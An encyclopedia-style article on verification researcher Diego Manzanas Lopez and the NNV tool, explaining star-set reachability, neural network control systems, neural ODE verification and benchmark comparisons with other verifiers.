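# Diego Manzanas Lopez and the formal verification of neural networks

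## Career at Vanderbilt and the problem he works on

Diego Manzanas Lopez is a research scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. He works on neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given set. He helped build NNV, the Neural Network Verification tool, an open-source MATLAB program that attempts such proofs, and he was first author of the 2023 paper on its second version. Much of his research deals with physical machines steered by neural networks, such as small cars and underwater vehicles.

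A neural network is a formula with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by working through examples, so no engineer writes down the rules the network follows, and reading the numbers afterwards explains very little. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, a yearly comparison of verification tools for control systems, trace the worry about this to an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group altered a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a well-trained network then put it in the wrong category. Such a mistake matters more in aircraft and cars, where engineers also want to use networks, than in a photo album.

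### Testing and proving

VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that Sasaki and colleagues use as a test problem, is a good example. When an intruder flies towards the pilot's aircraft, three numbers describe the encounter: the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft, and the seconds left until the horizontal distance between the two aircraft is zero. Every second, the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" or an order to climb at a certain rate. It chooses the advisory using nine small networks, one for each advisory the pilot may have received a second earlier. Each network turns the three numbers into nine scores, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

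Suppose an engineer wants to rule out an order to climb when the intruder is just overhead. The engineer must first define "just overhead" in numbers, for illustration an intruder 100 to 300 feet above, a climb rate of 0 to 5 feet per second, and 5 to 10 seconds to go. These ranges form a box of allowed inputs, X. The condition on the outputs is that the climb order never has the highest score. Together, the box and the condition make a specification: for every x in X, some advisory j has s(x, j) > s(x, climb), where s(x, j) is the score of advisory j on input x.

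Testing means picking points in the box and running the network on them. A hundred values of each input give a million test cases, which an ordinary computer can run quickly. Even if they all pass, the box holds infinitely many other points, and the network may still go wrong at one of them. The problem is far worse for images. A small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

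A failed test is much more conclusive than a passed one, because a single input that breaks the specification shows that it is false. The team behind CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, therefore starts with random simulations on most of the competition's problems. If one of them breaks the specification, the team checks that run again with a set-based calculation, because a simulation alone is not a proof. If none does, the team tries to prove that the specification holds.

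The proof has to cover every input in the box at once. NNV and similar tools do this by computing the reachable set, which here is every combination of nine scores that inputs from the box can produce. They then check whether that set overlaps the region where the climb order scores highest. If it doesn't, no input in the box, tested or not, can trigger the blunder.

Researchers most often check image networks for robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same under every input change up to a stated size. In *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, Manino (2026) starts a lecture on the field by observing that networks lack this property. For a picture x and a size ε, the specification requires the network to give the same label to every picture whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. A proof is local, covering only the neighbourhood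 of one picture, so each picture needs its own proof.

The collision-avoidance example has the same weakness. If the engineer's box stops at 5 seconds, the proof doesn't cover 4 seconds. If a faulty sensor gives the network the wrong altitude, the proof holds for that wrong altitude, which may not help the pilot. People still have to judge which specification to use, and a tool can prove a badly chosen one as rigorously as a good one.

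### When the answer is "unknown"

A verification method is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the specification holds. Soundness gives a proof its value. Many methods keep it but give up completeness for speed, so they can return "unknown" as well as "holds" or "violated".

A network small enough to work out by hand shows where that answer comes from. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that use the ReLU operation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. At most one unit is above zero for any x, so the output is the absolute value of x and lies between 0 and 1.

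A fast method can bound each unit separately. Each unit can reach any value from 0 to 1, so the method computes a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and also some values that cannot occur. If the specification requires the output to stay below 2.5, the method validly proves it. If the limit is 1.5, the requirement is true, but the method returns "unknown" because its range extends to 2. If the limit is 0.5, the requirement is false, but the range alone is inconclusive, and showing the violation takes a test at x = 1.

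Splitting the range of x at 0 settles the question. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always zero, so the output is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always zero, and the output is again at most 1. The output therefore stays below 1.5, and the specification holds. Complete methods for ReLU networks rely on this kind of case distinction, and they are slow because each unit that may be either on or off can double the number of cases. Each VerticalCAS network has five hidden layers of 20 units, and 100 units allow up to 2^100 on-off patterns, about 10^30. Most of those patterns never occur for a small box of inputs. Still, as Sasaki and colleagues note, neural network verification is NP-complete, and the known general methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

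In practice, "unknown" is a common result. In *NNV3*, the paper on the tool's latest version, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested whether a digit-reading network would still label each of 100 images correctly if the weights in one layer shifted by up to 0.2 per cent of their range. NNV proved that it would for 69 images. It returned "unknown" for the other 31 because of over-approximation, so all of them may still be safe. An older method proved only 13 using the same network and images.

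No single tool dominates the others. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* (here NNV means neural network verification, not the Vanderbilt tool) compared verifiers on the 2022 round of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly international competition for verification tools. nnenum and PeregriNN both did well in one category, but each solved many problems there that the other did not.

Even a complete answer about a single advisory does not show that a flight is safe, because the pilot reacts, the aircraft moves, and a second later the network receives new inputs that depend on its earlier advice. The flight is safe if the two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, the zone that VerticalCAS exists to avoid. To prove that they never do, a tool has to follow the network and the aircraft together through many steps, and any excess in the over-approximation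 at one step carries over to the next. A physical machine steered in a repeating loop by a neural network is called a neural network control system. Manzanas Lopez began working on these systems as a doctoral student.

### From physics to VeriVITAL

Before working on neural network verification, he studied physics, earning a bachelor's degree from Presbyterian College in South Carolina in 2017. The college's tennis-team profile, *Diego Manzanas*, describes a physics major from Madrid who was in his final year in 2016–17 and twice won his conference's Scholar-Athlete of the Year award. This is very probably the same person, since the college, subject and year all match.

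In autumn 2017 he joined the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory (VeriVITAL) at Vanderbilt. Its director, Taylor T. Johnson, had moved there from the University of Texas at Arlington a year earlier. According to Johnson's membership list, four doctoral students started that autumn, including Manzanas Lopez.

Much of his doctoral work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Vanderbilt's project in the programme, which studied machines with learned components, ran from 2018 to 2023 under Gabor Karsai, with Johnson as one of several co-leaders. Vanderbilt University's *Diego Manzanas Lopez*, a short profile from his student years, describes work on simulated unmanned underwater vehicles that went "from learning the models to safety verification". The models had to come first because a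 tool can only prove something about a vehicle's motion once it has a mathematical model of that motion. On his homepage, Manzanas Lopez writes that the project demonstrated his techniques on an underwater vehicle and a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car.

He also built machines for competitions. In 2019, he was on Vanderbilt's team at two races for one-tenth-scale autonomous cars and at a National Science Foundation (NSF) drone contest, where the task was an autonomous recovery mission. His homepage also lists a fastest lap in the racing contest at IROS 2020, a large robotics conference.

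Besides DARPA, Johnson's funders have included the US Air Force, the Navy, the National Security Agency and MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. By October 2025, the projects he had worked on over his career had received about $34.5 million in funding, including grants shared with other groups. Two NSF grants relate directly to NNV. One, from 2022 to 2024, went to Vanderbilt and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln to prepare NNV for industrial use. The other, from 2022 to 2025, supported verification in medical imaging. Johnson also co-founded VNN-COMP and the control-systems competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on. NNV has taken part in both, so his group has helped shape the contests used to evaluate its own software.

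Manzanas Lopez received a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Vanderbilt. His dissertation, *Learning and Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Components*, covers learning models from data, as well as proofs about vehicles and about networks built from differential equations. Johnson was his adviser, and the other committee members were Gautam Biswas, Radu Grosu, Yuankai Huo and Janos Sztipanovits. Sztipanovits also took part in the DARPA project. Manzanas Lopez was a graduate assistant until August 2022, when he began his research post at Vanderbilt.

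### The people he worked with

Hoang-Dung Tran, who had been in Johnson's group since 2015, was the senior student in this line of work and first author of most of the papers that led to NNV. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) cites two of them, one on analysing networks with star sets and one on running the calculation on several processors. Both list Tran first, Patrick Musau second and Manzanas Lopez third. On the first paper about the tool itself, *NNV* (2020), Manzanas Lopez was third of eight authors. So the founding ideas came more from Tran than from Manzanas Lopez, who took the lead on the tool with its second version.

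Tran left in 2020 for an assistant professorship at Nebraska–Lincoln, and in 2021 a technical committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave his thesis its dissertation award. The collaboration continued after he moved. *NNV 2.0*, the 2023 paper on the second version by Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, had two authors from each university, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists Tran, still at Nebraska–Lincoln, on the NNV team. Tran also co-authored an evaluation of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, led by Manzanas Lopez and published in the *Journal of Air Transportation* in October 2023.

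Musau's path most closely resembles Manzanas Lopez's. He too earned a physics degree in 2017, at Furman University, where he also studied applied mathematics, and he joined VeriVITAL in the same autumn. Both are co-authors of the early star-set papers, the 2020 tool paper and a 2021 journal article about a faster version of the star-set method. Manzanas Lopez is second author of the 2021 article and Musau is third. Johnson's list of former members includes Tran's next employer but not Musau's. Sung Woo Choi was at the University of Nebraska with Tran in 2023 and is the second author of the NNV 2.0 paper.

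### Since 2022

Johnson lists Manzanas Lopez as a postdoctoral researcher from autumn 2022, while Manzanas Lopez's own homepage gives his title as "research scientist" from August of that year. His place in author lists has shifted since then, and Johnson's CV includes six conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on which Manzanas Lopez is second or third author. On five of them, the first author is one of Johnson's doctoral students. The six papers cover malware detectors, fairness in financial decisions, video classification and, in three papers from May 2025, systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. Johnson has a DARPA grant on the last subject until 2027.

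Manzanas Lopez's job also includes teaching other people to use the methods. He was already presenting the tool in public as a student, in *NNV Demo*, and he writes that he has since been invited around the world to give tutorials on assurance for deep learning, with applications in security, medical imaging and control. Tumlin and colleagues list NNV tutorials at half a dozen venues, including the AI conference AAAI and the embedded-software conference EMSOFT, but don't name the teachers.

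The most recent dated evidence of where he works is the NNV3 paper of September 2026, which lists him fourth of eleven authors, with a Vanderbilt affiliation. Vanderbilt University's *Institute for Software Integrated Systems Staff*, an undated list, also has him as a research scientist. His role in the competitions seems to have changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists him first on the NNV team, while *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists Samuel Sasaki, Anne Tumlin and Ben Wooding first. Manzanas Lopez and Althoff head the author list of the 2025 report on control systems, but the three Vanderbilt authors on the 2026 report do not include him. A handover of competition duties would explain these changes, and his affiliation on the NNV3 paper makes that more likely than a departure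 from Vanderbilt.

His employer, Vanderbilt University's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, announced on its news page on 15 September 2026 that it had become the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. It was founded in 1998, according to its *About Us* page. His profile from his student years still lists him as a PhD student, directly beneath the title "Research Scientist".

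On his homepage, in a version from September 2025, Manzanas Lopez writes that his work "focuses on analyzing the safety and trustworthiness of AI", which describes nearly everything he has published with Johnson's group. He also lists a newer goal, to use generative AI to develop safe and robust intelligent systems automatically. So far he has tried to prove the safety of systems that others had already built, whereas under the newer goal AI would help build them.

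## Star sets and the NNV tool

To compute a reachable set, NNV has to write down infinitely many points at once and push them all through a network together. It mostly does this with star sets. A star set has a centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and limits on how far a point may lie along each direction. In the notation of Tumlin and colleagues, it contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

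The numbers α₁ to αₘ are weights, unrelated to the network's weights. P is a matrix and q is a list of numbers, so Pα ≤ q is shorthand for a set of linear inequalities, one for each row of P.

The box of aircraft encounters in the VerticalCAS example is a star set. Its centre is an intruder 200 feet above, a climb rate of 2.5 feet per second and 7.5 seconds to go. Its three directions are 100 feet of altitude, 2.5 feet per second of climb and 2.5 seconds, and six inequalities keep the weight on each direction between −1 and 1. Further inequalities would cut corners off the box, so a star can describe any bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. Bak and Duggirala used such sets in 2017 to analyse large linear systems, and Tran's group then applied them to neural networks.

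A typical layer begins with a linear step, in which the network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a list of numbers b. For a point in the star, the result is

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ.

The result is again a star, with a new centre, new directions and the same inequalities. The step is exact and takes only a few matrix multiplications. The group's older method stored inequalities on x itself and repeatedly converted between a list of a shape's faces and a list of its corners, which is slow. According to *NNV*, the 2020 paper on the tool, that method timed out on most of the networks in the paper's main test.

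After the linear step, the exact method applies ReLU one neuron at a time. If neuron i's input xᵢ is never negative in the star, ReLU changes nothing. If xᵢ is never positive, the method sets coordinate i to zero in the centre and in every direction. If xᵢ can take both signs, the method cuts the star in two. One piece gains the inequality xᵢ ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gains xᵢ < 0, and its coordinate i is set to zero. Since xᵢ is a linear expression in the weights, each cut adds just one row to P.

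Later neurons can cut both pieces again, so N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, one for each on-off pattern. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives steering advice, is a standard test problem in the field, with 45 networks of 300 hidden neurons each. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that introduced the method, reports one test in which one of these networks produced only 421 stars.

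The team then checked a modified requirement that this network violates, and 60 of the 421 stars reached the unsafe region. Every star keeps the weights of the original input set, so the team could trace those 60 back to the inputs that produced them. In about one second, this gave the complete set of inputs that cause the violation. Random testing can quickly find one such input but not all of them.

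### Keeping a single star

The approximate method avoids the cuts. Suppose a neuron's input x ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The graph of ReLU over that range is a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising. The method gives the neuron's output y a new weight of its own and requires only that

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the bent line. Each such neuron adds one weight and three inequalities to the star instead of splitting it, so the number of stars does not multiply. DeepPoly, a rival method from ETH Zurich, keeps only one of the two lower limits on y, which makes its sets looser.

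Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and an output equal to the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0. Suppose the specification requires it to be at most 0.25.

Interval bounds treat the neurons separately. Each can reach any value from 0 to 1, so their difference appears to range from −1 to 1, and the answer is "unknown". The triangle method gives a tighter range because it uses the fact that both neurons share the same x. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the top edge of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. The triangle is tallest at x = 0, where y can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The triangle allows one neuron to be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the difference appears to range from −0.5 to 0.5. This range is half as wide but still extends past 0.25, so the answer is again "unknown".

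The exact method starts from the star x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 and cuts it at the first neuron. In the piece where α ≥ 0, the second neuron's input is also nonnegative, so no further cut is needed, and the output is α − α = 0. In the piece where α < 0, both neurons give 0. The method ends with two stars, although two neurons could have produced four. Both stars have an output of exactly 0, which proves the requirement.

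Both methods need l and u for each neuron. Finding them precisely requires linear programming, which calculates the smallest or largest value that a linear expression can take under linear constraints. A computer can solve one linear program easily, but a large network may need many thousands, and they become harder in later layers as the inequalities accumulate.

NNV can avoid many of these linear programs by first checking a zonotope that encloses each star. A zonotope is a star whose weights can each take any value between −1 and 1, with no other constraints, so simple addition gives its bounds. If the centre of one coordinate is 3 and the directions contribute 1 and −1.5, the coordinate lies between 0.5 and 5.5. If the zonotope's range for a neuron lies entirely on one side of zero, the star's range does too, and NNV can skip the linear programs for that neuron without losing precision.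 Tran, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and six co-authors published this shortcut in 2021 in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*.

Relaxed methods go further and lose precision. The user chooses a percentage of the linear programs to skip, and the method uses rough bounds in their place. Rougher bounds produce bigger triangles and a looser reachable set. NNV can pick the programs at random or by the estimated range, bounds or triangle area of each neuron. In *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021), Tran, Pal and colleagues found that relaxation saved a lot of time on networks where ReLU layers took up most of the calculation.

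All these methods are sound. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the tool's documentation, an overlap with the unsafe region proves a violation if the exact method computed the set, but may be an artefact if the approximate method did. NNV can then run random inputs through the network to look for a real violation.

### From the 2019 paper to NNV 2.0

The prototype in the 2019 paper was already called NNV. The version of the paper on Vanderbilt's project site lists Manzanas Lopez as second author instead of third.

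The paper's main table covers 17 ACAS Xu problems, and the requirement holds in all of them. The approximate star method proved 14, DeepPoly's method 6 and a zonotope method 5. The zonotope method took about a tenth of a second or less per problem, while the star method usually took about six seconds. The team had rewritten the other two methods inside its own software, so the table compares the mathematics more than the finished tools.

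The exact method proved all 17 and was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier. Much of that lead came from running the star method on 90 processor cores, since Reluplex could not split its work in the same way. On one of the problems, run on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

By 2020, NNV supported several kinds of set, including stars and zonotopes, and could check neural network control systems and convolutional networks, the usual kind for recognising images. For convolutional networks it used ImageStars, star sets whose centre and directions are images instead of lists of numbers. VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, the tool's code page, credits the ImageStar paper to Tran, Bak, Xiang and Johnson, but not to Manzanas Lopez.

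The 2020 paper tested two requirements, known as properties 3 and 4, on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. On four cores, NNV's exact method decided all 90 problems in about 31 minutes, compared with more than 11 hours for Reluplex and just over 7 minutes for ReluVal, another complete tool. NNV's approximate method took 71 seconds and proved 61 of the 84 problems where the requirement holds.

Manzanas Lopez ended his April 2020 demonstration with three goals: support for segmentation networks, better support for convolutional ones, and a tool that was easier to use. NNV 2.0, which he published in 2023 with Choi, Tran and Johnson, made progress on all three. Besides segmentation networks, it added support for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and neural ODEs, on which Manzanas Lopez had led the work. It could also read networks and specifications in the field's standard file formats, ONNX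 and VNN-LIB. Internally, it replaced separate code for each type of network with a common structure.

Manzanas Lopez co-wrote Tran's paper on segmentation and relaxed methods but not the one on recurrent networks, which Tran wrote with Choi and four others. Apart from his work on neural ODEs, his largest contribution to NNV 2.0 was therefore probably turning a collection of research methods into one usable program. The code page still lists him and Tran as its contacts.

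A recurrent network has a memory that it updates at every step of a sequence. Tran and Choi's method computes the set of possible memory states at each step from the previous set and the new input, whereas some older verifiers copy the network once for each step and check the resulting long network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried the method on three small speaker-recognition networks. They tested each network on the same five inputs with sequences of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, for a total of 20 cases per network. NNV proved in 19, 19 and 18 cases, respectively, that the network would still recognise the same speaker when the inputs changed by up to 0.01. The result is encouraging but rests on only five inputs.

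The segmentation test was smaller still. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so a proof has to cover thousands of decisions. The team took one random image containing several handwritten digits and allowed some of its pixels to become brighter. For one network, NNV proved in 55 seconds that 97.2 per cent of the pixels would keep the correct label. For another, which enlarges its internal image in a different way, it proved this for 98.1 per cent in 7 seconds. The test shows that the software works on such networks, but one image gives little evidence of how robust they usually are. With much larger segmentation networks, according to VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, NNV's star methods ran out of memory.

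### Comparisons with MathWorks' verifier

For the 2023 paper, the team also compared NNV with MathWorks' commercial verifier for MATLAB, using the same 90 ACAS Xu problems as in 2020. A tool decides a problem if it proves or disproves the requirement.

| Method | Proved | Shown false | Undecided | Time in seconds, properties 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 12 | 4 | 74 | 0.14 and 0.14 |
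| NNV, approximate | 61 | 6 | 23 | 0.64 and 0.65 |
| NNV, 25% relaxed | 14 | 6 | 70 | 0.62 and 0.64 |
| NNV, 50% relaxed | 3 | 4 | 83 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| NNV, 75% relaxed | 2 | 0 | 88 | 0.38 and 0.36 |
| NNV, 100% relaxed | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| NNV, exact, eight cores | 84 | 6 | 0 | 522 and 90 |

MathWorks' verifier decided 18 per cent of the problems, NNV's approximate method 74 per cent and its exact method 100 per cent. The paper doesn't say whether the times are averages or totals, but the approximate method's times are close to its per-problem averages in a later test.

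The relaxed methods did badly on the ACAS Xu networks. Skipping a quarter of the linear programs cut the number of decided problems from 67 to 20 and saved almost no time, because the networks are small enough that the full approximate method takes under a second.

The gap between the tools was narrower on 50 problems from networks trained by trial and error, where NNV decided 46 and MathWorks' verifier decided 31. Neither tool decided any of ten problems from a third set. NNV also decided 11 of 30 problems on image networks, which MathWorks' verifier did not support in that test.

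Tumlin and colleagues repeated the comparison for their September 2026 paper, using the MathWorks release R2025b and 20 problems for each of the two ACAS Xu properties. MathWorks' verifier found four violations among the 40 problems and proved no requirements. NNV's approximate method proved 19 requirements and found six violations, taking less than a second per problem on average. The exact method can in theory decide every problem, but it reached the 15-minute time limit on 17 of them. It proved 17 requirements and found six violations, so it decided two fewer problems than the approximate method.

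MathWorks' result was poor because R2025b offered only interval bounds for specifications that compare scores with one another. Property 3 is one of these, since it requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, which in ACAS Xu would make it the chosen advice. Interval bounds give each score a separate range and don't record which scores occur together, the same problem as with the two identical neurons in the earlier example. If the ranges overlap, the answer is "unknown", even when one score is lower than the other for every input.

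R2025b also had a more precise method, which MathWorks describes as equivalent to DeepPoly, but it accepted only specifications about which label scores highest. On an image network where the team could use this method, NNV and MathWorks' verifier both proved all 25 cases at each of four sizes of input change. MathWorks' verifier took about 10 seconds at every size, while NNV's time rose from 6 seconds for the smallest change to 35 for the largest. The two tools also tied on a set of 62 problems about predicting how long equipment will last. Neither proved any of the 30 image problems from 2023, but NNV found ten violations and MathWorks' verifier found nine.

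How many problems NNV can decide with relaxation depends heavily on the network. On the networks trained by trial and error, NNV skipped half of the linear programs and still decided 46 of 50 problems, as many as the full approximate method, and its average time fell from 0.14 to 0.08 seconds. On ACAS Xu, NNV decided only 6 of 40 with the same setting.

NNV's developers ran both comparisons, and MathWorks has since changed its product. Release R2026a added an interface to α,β-CROWN, a verifier from an outside research group. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes the verifier as complete for networks whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs or similar functions. Another example for the same release, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, covers every ACAS Xu property in the competition's test set. A new comparison on these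 problems could therefore produce very different results.

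## Verifying systems that change over time

A network that behaves well on its own can still steer a car into danger, because the outcome also depends on how the car responds. The 2020 paper *NNV* gives an example, an adaptive cruise controller that keeps a car at 30 metres per second and slows it down when the car in front gets too close. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons, and it sets the car's acceleration ten times a second. In the test, the car in front is about 60 metres ahead when its driver brakes hard. For the next five seconds, the gap must not fall below a safe distance of

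10 + 1.4v metres,

where v is the following car's speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, that is 52 metres.

Tran's team divided the front car's possible starting speeds, 24 to 30 metres per second, into six ranges. Using a model of the two cars without friction, NNV proved the requirement for the three faster ranges and found violations in the three slower ones. When the team added a small friction term and kept the same network, NNV found violations in all six. The team had trained the network on the frictionless model, and warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail in real vehicles for the same reason. But friction may not explain the whole difference, because the frictionless model also advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the other moved continuously.

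In an aircraft, the outcome also depends on the pilot. Sasaki and colleagues report on a VerticalCAS scenario in which the intruder is about 130 feet below a descending aircraft, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot follows the system's advice but can choose among several accelerations that comply with it. If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays clear even when the pilot always picks the worst acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, it stays clear if the pilot always picks the middle one, but not if the pilot picks the worst. At 25.5 feet per second, it gets too close in both cases.

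### Going round the loop

To check such a system, NNV starts with a set of possible states. For the two cars, this is a range for each position, speed and acceleration. NNV passes the set through the network, which gives a set of possible commands. It then computes the states the cars can reach a tenth of a second later and starts the next round from that set. Five seconds of driving take 50 rounds. The system is safe if none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region.

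Let x be a car's position in metres relative to the centre of its lane, and suppose a network steers by the rule u = −x. In each round the car moves to x + 0.5u, which equals 0.5x, so its distance from the centre halves. If it starts within a metre of the centre, it is within a millimetre after ten rounds.

If a tool records only the ranges of x and u, both from −1 to 1, it has no record of which u goes with which x, so it must allow for x = 1 together with u = 1. The range of x after one round becomes −1.5 to 1.5. Each further round multiplies it by 1.5, and after ten rounds the computed range extends 58 metres from the centre.

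Star sets avoid this error because the state and the command share the same weights. If x = α, then u = −α, and the next state is 0.5α. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and three co-authors extended the star method to control systems in a 2019 paper that included an automatic braking system. The exact method can keep splitting stars in every round, so NNV's faster method encloses all the stars in a single box at the end of each round.

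The box adds its own error, which researchers call wrapping error. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees in each round. The smallest upright box around the turned square is about 1.41 times as wide, and the next round starts from that larger box. After eight rounds the square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

### Learning the model first

Manzanas Lopez's dissertation, *Learning and Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Components*, begins with a method for learning the necessary model of a machine's motion from data. The model is a hybrid automaton, which combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes. In a heated room, for example, the temperature follows one equation when the heater is on and another when it is off, and a thermostat switches between them. To learn such a model from recorded temperatures, a program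 has to find the modes, an equation for each, and the conditions that trigger a switch. His method allows nonlinear equations.

The dissertation then presents case studies of autonomous systems with feedforward controllers, which are networks that pass data through their layers once, in order, like the one in the cruise-control example. Its last part covers neural ODEs, which can be part of a controller or a learned model of the machine. Manzanas Lopez built and raced small autonomous cars, but the racing-car proofs he cites in his neural ODE work are by Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues.

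### Neural ODEs

An ordinary network transforms its input in a fixed number of steps, one for each layer. A neural ODE, a design that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, transforms it continuously. A network g gives the rate at which the state z changes,

dz/dt = g(z),

and the output is the value of z after a set time. In the simplest interesting case, g(z) = −z, and the solution is z(t) = z(0)e^(−t). If z starts between 0.9 and 1.1, it lies between about 0.331 and 0.405 after one time unit.

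A neural ODE can replace a stack of similar layers in an image classifier, where only this final range matters. If the equation describes a moving machine, a safety proof has to cover every moment of the motion, so the range to check is 0.331 to 1.1.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau, Nathaniel Hamilton and Johnson extended verification to any sequence of layers that contains at least one neural ODE in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). Earlier work had covered only neural ODEs without ordinary layers. The class includes some control systems. For example, if a neural ODE models the cars, 50 rounds of cruise control amount to one long network in which the controller and the neural ODE alternate 50 times.

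The method depends on whether g is linear. If g(z) = Az + c, the state at a given time is a fixed matrix multiplied by the starting state, plus a fixed vector. Stars can represent the result exactly, as with the linear step of an ordinary layer. In the example, the star 1 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, becomes about 0.368 + 0.0368α.

If g contains a curved function such as tanh, no single matrix describes the motion. The software then uses CORA, which represents the set as a zonotope or a related shape called a polynomial zonotope. CORA moves the set forward in short time steps and enlarges it to cover the approximation error.

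The software works through the network in order, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. A zonotope is a special kind of star, so the zonotope computed for a nonlinear neural ODE can go straight into an ordinary layer. A star entering a nonlinear neural ODE may first need to be enclosed in a slightly larger zonotope. The method is sound but not complete.

### What the experiments showed

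The team compared NNVODE, its extension of NNV, with three other tools. Flow* and JuliaReach analyse differential equations in general. GoTube can handle neural ODEs, but its results hold only with a stated level of statistical confidence. None of the three supported the general class, so the team used single neural ODEs with no ordinary layers for the comparison. The times below are in seconds, and the limit was two hours.

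| Problem | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral, 10 seconds of motion | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral, 10 seconds | timed out | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor, 10 seconds | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, 2 seconds | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

NNVODE did well on the attractor, a system that settles towards a fixed state, but took more than 20 times as long as JuliaReach on the cart and pole. JuliaReach also produced tighter sets on every problem except the linear spiral. NNVODE's main advantage was therefore the range of networks it could handle. The team tried only three to five settings for each problem and said it was not expert in every tool, so the other tools might do better with more experienced users.

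For cruise control, the team replaced the usual equations for the cars with neural ODEs learned from simulated driving. Position and speed still followed the laws of motion, and the learned network supplied only the rate at which acceleration changes. With the same controller, proving that the cars kept a safe distance took the software 14.9 seconds for the original equations, 0.86 seconds for a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds for a nonlinear one. The linear model gave the loosest set of reachable states, but it was still tight enough to prove safety.

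These proofs don't contradict the violations from 2020, because the team used the much gentler cruise-control problem from the ARCH competitions. In the version that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, compared with 5 in the earlier test. In the 2023 paper on NNV 2.0, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues again proved that the car keeps a safe distance, this time with a nonlinear neural ODE. All the neural ODE proofs apply to the learned models and don't limit how far a real car may differ from them.

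The 2022 paper also reports tests of six networks that read handwritten digits, with 50 images for each type and size of change. When every pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, the software proved robustness for at least 49 of the 50 images on every network. (The paper's text gives 0.05 as the smallest change, but its results table has 0.5.) With changes of up to 2, it proved robustness for 43 images on the smallest convolutional network and for all 50 on the largest, where each proof took about 29 minutes on average.

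In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked two of the convolutional networks on five random images each, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5. NNV proved robustness in every case, taking an average of 16.3 seconds per image for the smaller network and 119.9 for the larger. These results are little evidence of how robust the networks are in use, because they cover only five images per network and barely perceptible changes.

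Verifying the image networks was feasible largely because their neural ODEs were linear. The largest had 2,704 dimensions, whereas nonlinear neural ODEs became difficult to verify with only a handful of dimensions. For a damped oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest, the fastest nonlinear method took 34 seconds in two dimensions, 146 in three and 441 in four. None of the other three methods finished the four-dimensional version within two hours. In a test of networks with two nonlinear neural ODEs each, one calculation took 20 minutes even though none had more than five dimensions.

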